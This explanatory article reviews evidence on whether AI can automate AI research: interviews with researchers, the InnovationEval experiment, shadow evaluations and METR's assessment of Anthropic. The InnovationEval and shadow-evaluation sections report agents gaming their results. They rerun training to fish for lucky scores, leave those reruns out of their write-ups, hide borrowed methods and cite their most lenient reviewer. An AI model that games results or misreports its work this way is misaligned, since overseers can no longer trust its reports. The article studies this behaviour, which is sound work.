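Owen and his colleague Yafah Edelman also discussed the future of AI in *The 2045 Superintelligence Timeline*, an episode of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's podcast, the a16z Show. The episode summary attributes the forecasts to "Epoch AI researchers", so it isn't a safe source for Owen's own views. One forecast was that AI could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about how the primes are distributed, in five years, and another was that 10% of current jobs would vanish this decade. The summary is blunter about energy than the 2030 report, describing the supposed bottleneck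 as companies complaining that they have to pay twice as much for power.

### Biology, weather and everyday work

It is too early to judge most of the biology forecasts. Scientists are using the tools. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge help from language models, almost as many as acknowledge specialized tools like AlphaFold. But there has been no jump in biology like the one in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scores 60.3% and 37.1% on two biology benchmarks in OpenAI's results, compared with 59.9% and 32.3% for its predecessor. That fits Epoch's expectation that fields with quick, checkable answers would advance first. The drug forecast can't be tested until 2030, and the weather forecast was too vague to be proved wrong.

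It is hard to tell how much these scores mean for ordinary work, because benchmark tasks are short, well defined and usually gradable by computer, unlike most jobs. Epoch AI accepted that AI would probably solve a benchmark before fully mastering the underlying skill, but argued that even an imperfect benchmark reflects some real progress.

Epoch's later work supports both halves of that answer. A January 2026 review in Epoch's *The future of AI* found that forecasters had been mostly right about benchmarks in 2025, while their forecasts of real-world effects had mixed results. In July Epoch reported that leading models did not improve over 30 rounds of a board game and stayed far below expert players. In November it tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on its capabilities index, and none met the standard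 Epoch sets for an employee.

This is consistent with the forecast of 10% to 20% higher productivity, because an assistant can save time without being good enough to replace anyone. Testing that forecast would require trials with working scientists, similar to the trials researchers have run with programmers.

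## Whether AI can automate AI research: interviews and an experiment

Epoch's 2030 report allowed that progress could be faster than forecast if AI took over much of AI research. Owen had already studied that possibility in 2024, by asking AI researchers which parts of their jobs AI could do. In 2026 he tested AI agents on a whole research project. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, writing and running programs as it goes.)

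### What eight researchers expected in 2024

Owen asked eight researchers and engineers from companies, nonprofits and universities open-ended questions and looked for recurring themes in their answers. Surveys had already shown that researchers disagree about automation, but not why. Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), the full version of his interview report, cites an AI Impacts survey in which over half of researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI could do all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044, while individual predictions ranged from years to centuries.

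The eight interviewees described their work as a cycle of forming hypotheses, running experiments and analyzing results. Good ideas were vital but took relatively little time. Writing and debugging code took much more, even for senior people. All eight expected engineering to drive automation over the next five years. They thought choosing a research direction and interpreting results would be harder for AI.

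The researchers interviewed disagreed about how far automation would go. Two expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a plain-language description, which could automate at least half of their own current work. Two expected only a modest effect, and one researcher called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four expected better assistants but little full automation.

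Owen also showed them two sample tasks from tests then being developed for AI agents. In one, the agent gets the code and weights of a trained model, replaces its attention mechanism with sparse attention, trains it further and measures the result. Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others, and sparse attention saves computation by skipping many of the pairs. In the other, the agent has to fix a program whose parallel operations on an Nvidia chip interfere with one another.

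Six of the eight thought that agents able to do such tasks would automate a substantial share of their working hours. One, who had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, put the share at 60%. A skeptic thought the same agent would save hours or days on a project of several months. This researcher also thought the debugging task was too easy, because the program produces an error. It is much harder to find out why code that runs without errors gives wrong results.

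The researchers named five obstacles to automating their work: reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long inputs, deep reasoning and novelty. Reliability matters even when an agent reports that a new method failed, because the researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. Novelty is a problem because some training methods work only at very large scales, so there are few earlier examples to learn from.

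Owen's eight interviews can show why researchers disagree, but not how common each view is. Even in a random sample, which his was not, a view held by two of eight people would be compatible with anywhere from 3% to 65% of all researchers holding it. Owen also pointed out that saving hours of work may not speed up progress, because a project can still be short of compute.

A year later, in August and September 2025, another team interviewed 25 researchers from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asked more about the consequences. The researchers expected agents to get better at coding and mathematics and eventually at AI development, gradually changing from assistants into autonomous developers. Their predictions diverged beyond that point, with academics more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. This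 difference suggests Owen's counts also depended partly on whom he asked. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

### InnovationEval

One of the researchers interviewed in 2024 said that some work would be hard to automate, such as figuring out how to raise a model's score from 75% to 80%. Owen's experiment, InnovationEval, sets agents a similar task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes it as a test of whether an agent can discover a machine learning technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the agent has never seen.

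The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way of improving a model after pretraining. In SDPO the model acts as its own teacher, instead of learning from a stronger model as in ordinary distillation. After a failed attempt, it gets feedback on what went wrong, which helps it better predict what the answer should have been. Training then moves the model toward those predictions so that it does better next time without the feedback.

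Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one chip running for about four months. Each had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyze the results and keep going until it succeeded or gave up. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the answer. Owen and Bye measured success as a share of the human technique's improvement over a strong existing method, the baseline:

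share of gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, on a generous assessment. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, Sol's method would have scored 53.5. But the method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and counted only the part of the method that was within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%, or a score of 51.5 in the example. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement.

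The article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", refers to the agents' write-ups. When they were making little progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances at a lucky score. Suppose a method no better than the baseline averages 50, with a standard deviation of one point between runs. The best of ten runs would then score about 51.5 on average by chance, which would look like 15% of SDPO's gain.

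The transcripts show that both agents recognized that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups explained the agents' mechanisms at length, though these did little. They barely acknowledged the existing work behind the mechanisms. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. Whatever the cause, a person has to check all the results carefully, which uses up some of the time the agents save.

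GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while the work was under way, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and showed signs of having memorized it. Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO when it presented its method, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. In a further experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts scored as well as the original.

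Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. Fable 5.1's attempt also fits the reliability problem described in the 2024 interviews. SDPO works, so the agent's bad results probably came from a faulty implementation, but it apparently took them as evidence against the method.

Owen's full report is subtitled "Early evidence from InnovationEval: No", and "early" is an important qualification because the result concerns only one innovation in one area of machine learning. That innovation, SDPO, may be unusually hard for an agent to find. It is also a known success, whereas many human projects discover nothing useful, so a capable research team with the same budget might also have achieved little of SDPO's gain. The experiment therefore shows that these agents couldn't match a good published result, not that they are worse than a typical researcher.

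Owen will also need a new paper for each generation of models, because a model that has already learned from a paper may score highly only by remembering it.

### The shadow evaluations

In a separate experiment in July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had human experts judge an AI agent's research. They took two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave an agent the research question behind each, six days and $3,000 in computing credits to write its own paper. The original authors then reviewed the result. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Its advantage over ordinary peer review is that the reviewers have just spent months on the same problem.

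One project was to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was to build a fault detector for a type of neural network. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues report that it completed all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story. A second model in a different setup failed in the same ways.

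Most of the failures came from poor judgment. The agent misjudged what makes research publishable, responded to flaws in its design with little creativity and kept pursuing dead ends. It also drifted from its instructions and left much of its time and compute unused.

The agent had software that simulated peer review, and its self-review flagged many of the problems that the human experts later raised. R&D World reported that one paper went through ten rounds of revision without the software ever accepting it. The agent largely failed to fix the problems, and its final reports cited the most lenient of its review tools, which resembles the selective reporting in InnovationEval. Huxiu gave a more favorable account of the agent's honesty, crediting it with catching its own fabrications and not gaming its score.

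These results suggest that the researchers in 2024 correctly predicted what AI would automate first, but that most of them expected it to take longer than it did. Six of the eight doubted that agents would soon manage even the sample engineering tasks. Two years later, agents did all the engineering for two research projects, although two projects are a small sample.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

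Research at Anthropic, a leading AI company, has sped up even though AI agents fail at whole projects. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

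Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

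METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and AI raised that to 2 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

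Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help its competitors. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but readers still have to trust its judgment, especially on the 80%. The estimate is also narrower than some news coverage suggested. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR measured benchmark scores, and the link between those and broader abilities is uncertain.

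### How agents help without finishing a project

METR's findings are compatible with Owen's. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. An agent can save a researcher a lot of time without doing that. If p is the share of working time that goes to tasks AI can help with, and AI makes those tasks s times faster, the overall gain is:

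speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

One researcher Owen interviewed in 2024 thought an agent could do the work that fills 60% of their time. If AI made that work five times faster, the researcher would work 1.9 times as fast overall. If it took no time, the speedup would still be only 2.5-fold, because the other 40% would remain. If checking the agent's work took a tenth of the original working time, the 1.9-fold speedup would fall to 1.6-fold. With this division of work, a person still chooses the idea and decides when to drop it, so the agents' poor judgment does less harm.

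METR tried to measure such gains directly in a pilot experiment, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight working hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Five of Owen's eight participants had suggested this kind of test of people's productivity with AI. The pilot covers only one task, with an easily measured goal, and doesn't show how people would do without AI. Still, Fable 5's technique in InnovationEval improved nothing, so a model's failure at a whole project is weak evidence about its value as an assistant.

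When individuals work faster, their company doesn't speed up to the same degree. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, while METR estimates that progress has only doubled. More code doesn't always mean more useful work, and experiments need compute as well as code.

### Where the findings still conflict

The evidence on research judgment is harder to reconcile. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. Each model gets a fixed research problem, and a separate coding agent carries out its experiments. Across eight tasks, the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of the model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the expert's.

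This seems to contradict the shadow evaluations, where poor judgment was the main problem. Part of the explanation may be that TasteVal gives the agent a score to improve, while in the shadow evaluations the agent had to recognize for itself what was worth publishing. But agents did badly on InnovationEval even though it also provided a score. TasteVal's smaller budget may matter more, because a limit of 40 hours on an H100 GPU, compared with 3,000 GPU-hours in InnovationEval, may favor quick improvements over new ideas.

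TasteVal also gives mixed evidence on whether progress has sped up. Measured by compute saved, the best models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Final scores show no acceleration, with performance doubling about every 14.6 months.

A smaller conflict concerns engineering. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do all of it, while Owen and Bye found that agents struggled to implement a technique they already knew. Both findings can be true if writing code that runs is much easier than getting a method's full benefit from that code. The skeptic in Owen's interviews had similarly distinguished bugs that produce an error from bugs that only produce wrong results.

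The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, considers existing evidence insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* adds that useful information depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. InnovationEval avoids some of that dependence because outside researchers can run it on models available to them. It also covers coming up with a new technique, which is largely missing from RE-Bench, a benchmark Epoch expected AI to solve in 2027.

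### Owen on self-improving AI

Owen and Bye open their article by noting that many people, including AI companies, say recursively self-improving AI could be extremely dangerous. Such AI would build better AI, which would then build better AI in turn. Owen and Bye don't give their own estimate of the danger in the opening.

Owen wrote in 2024 that change might become rapid if AI could greatly accelerate AI research, and that some idea of the timing would help society understand, govern and respond to it. In October 2026, he and Bye judged AI to be "far from automating AI R&D", but said that progress had been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. They plan to repeat InnovationEval with more innovations and hope it will give early signs of automation.

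In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
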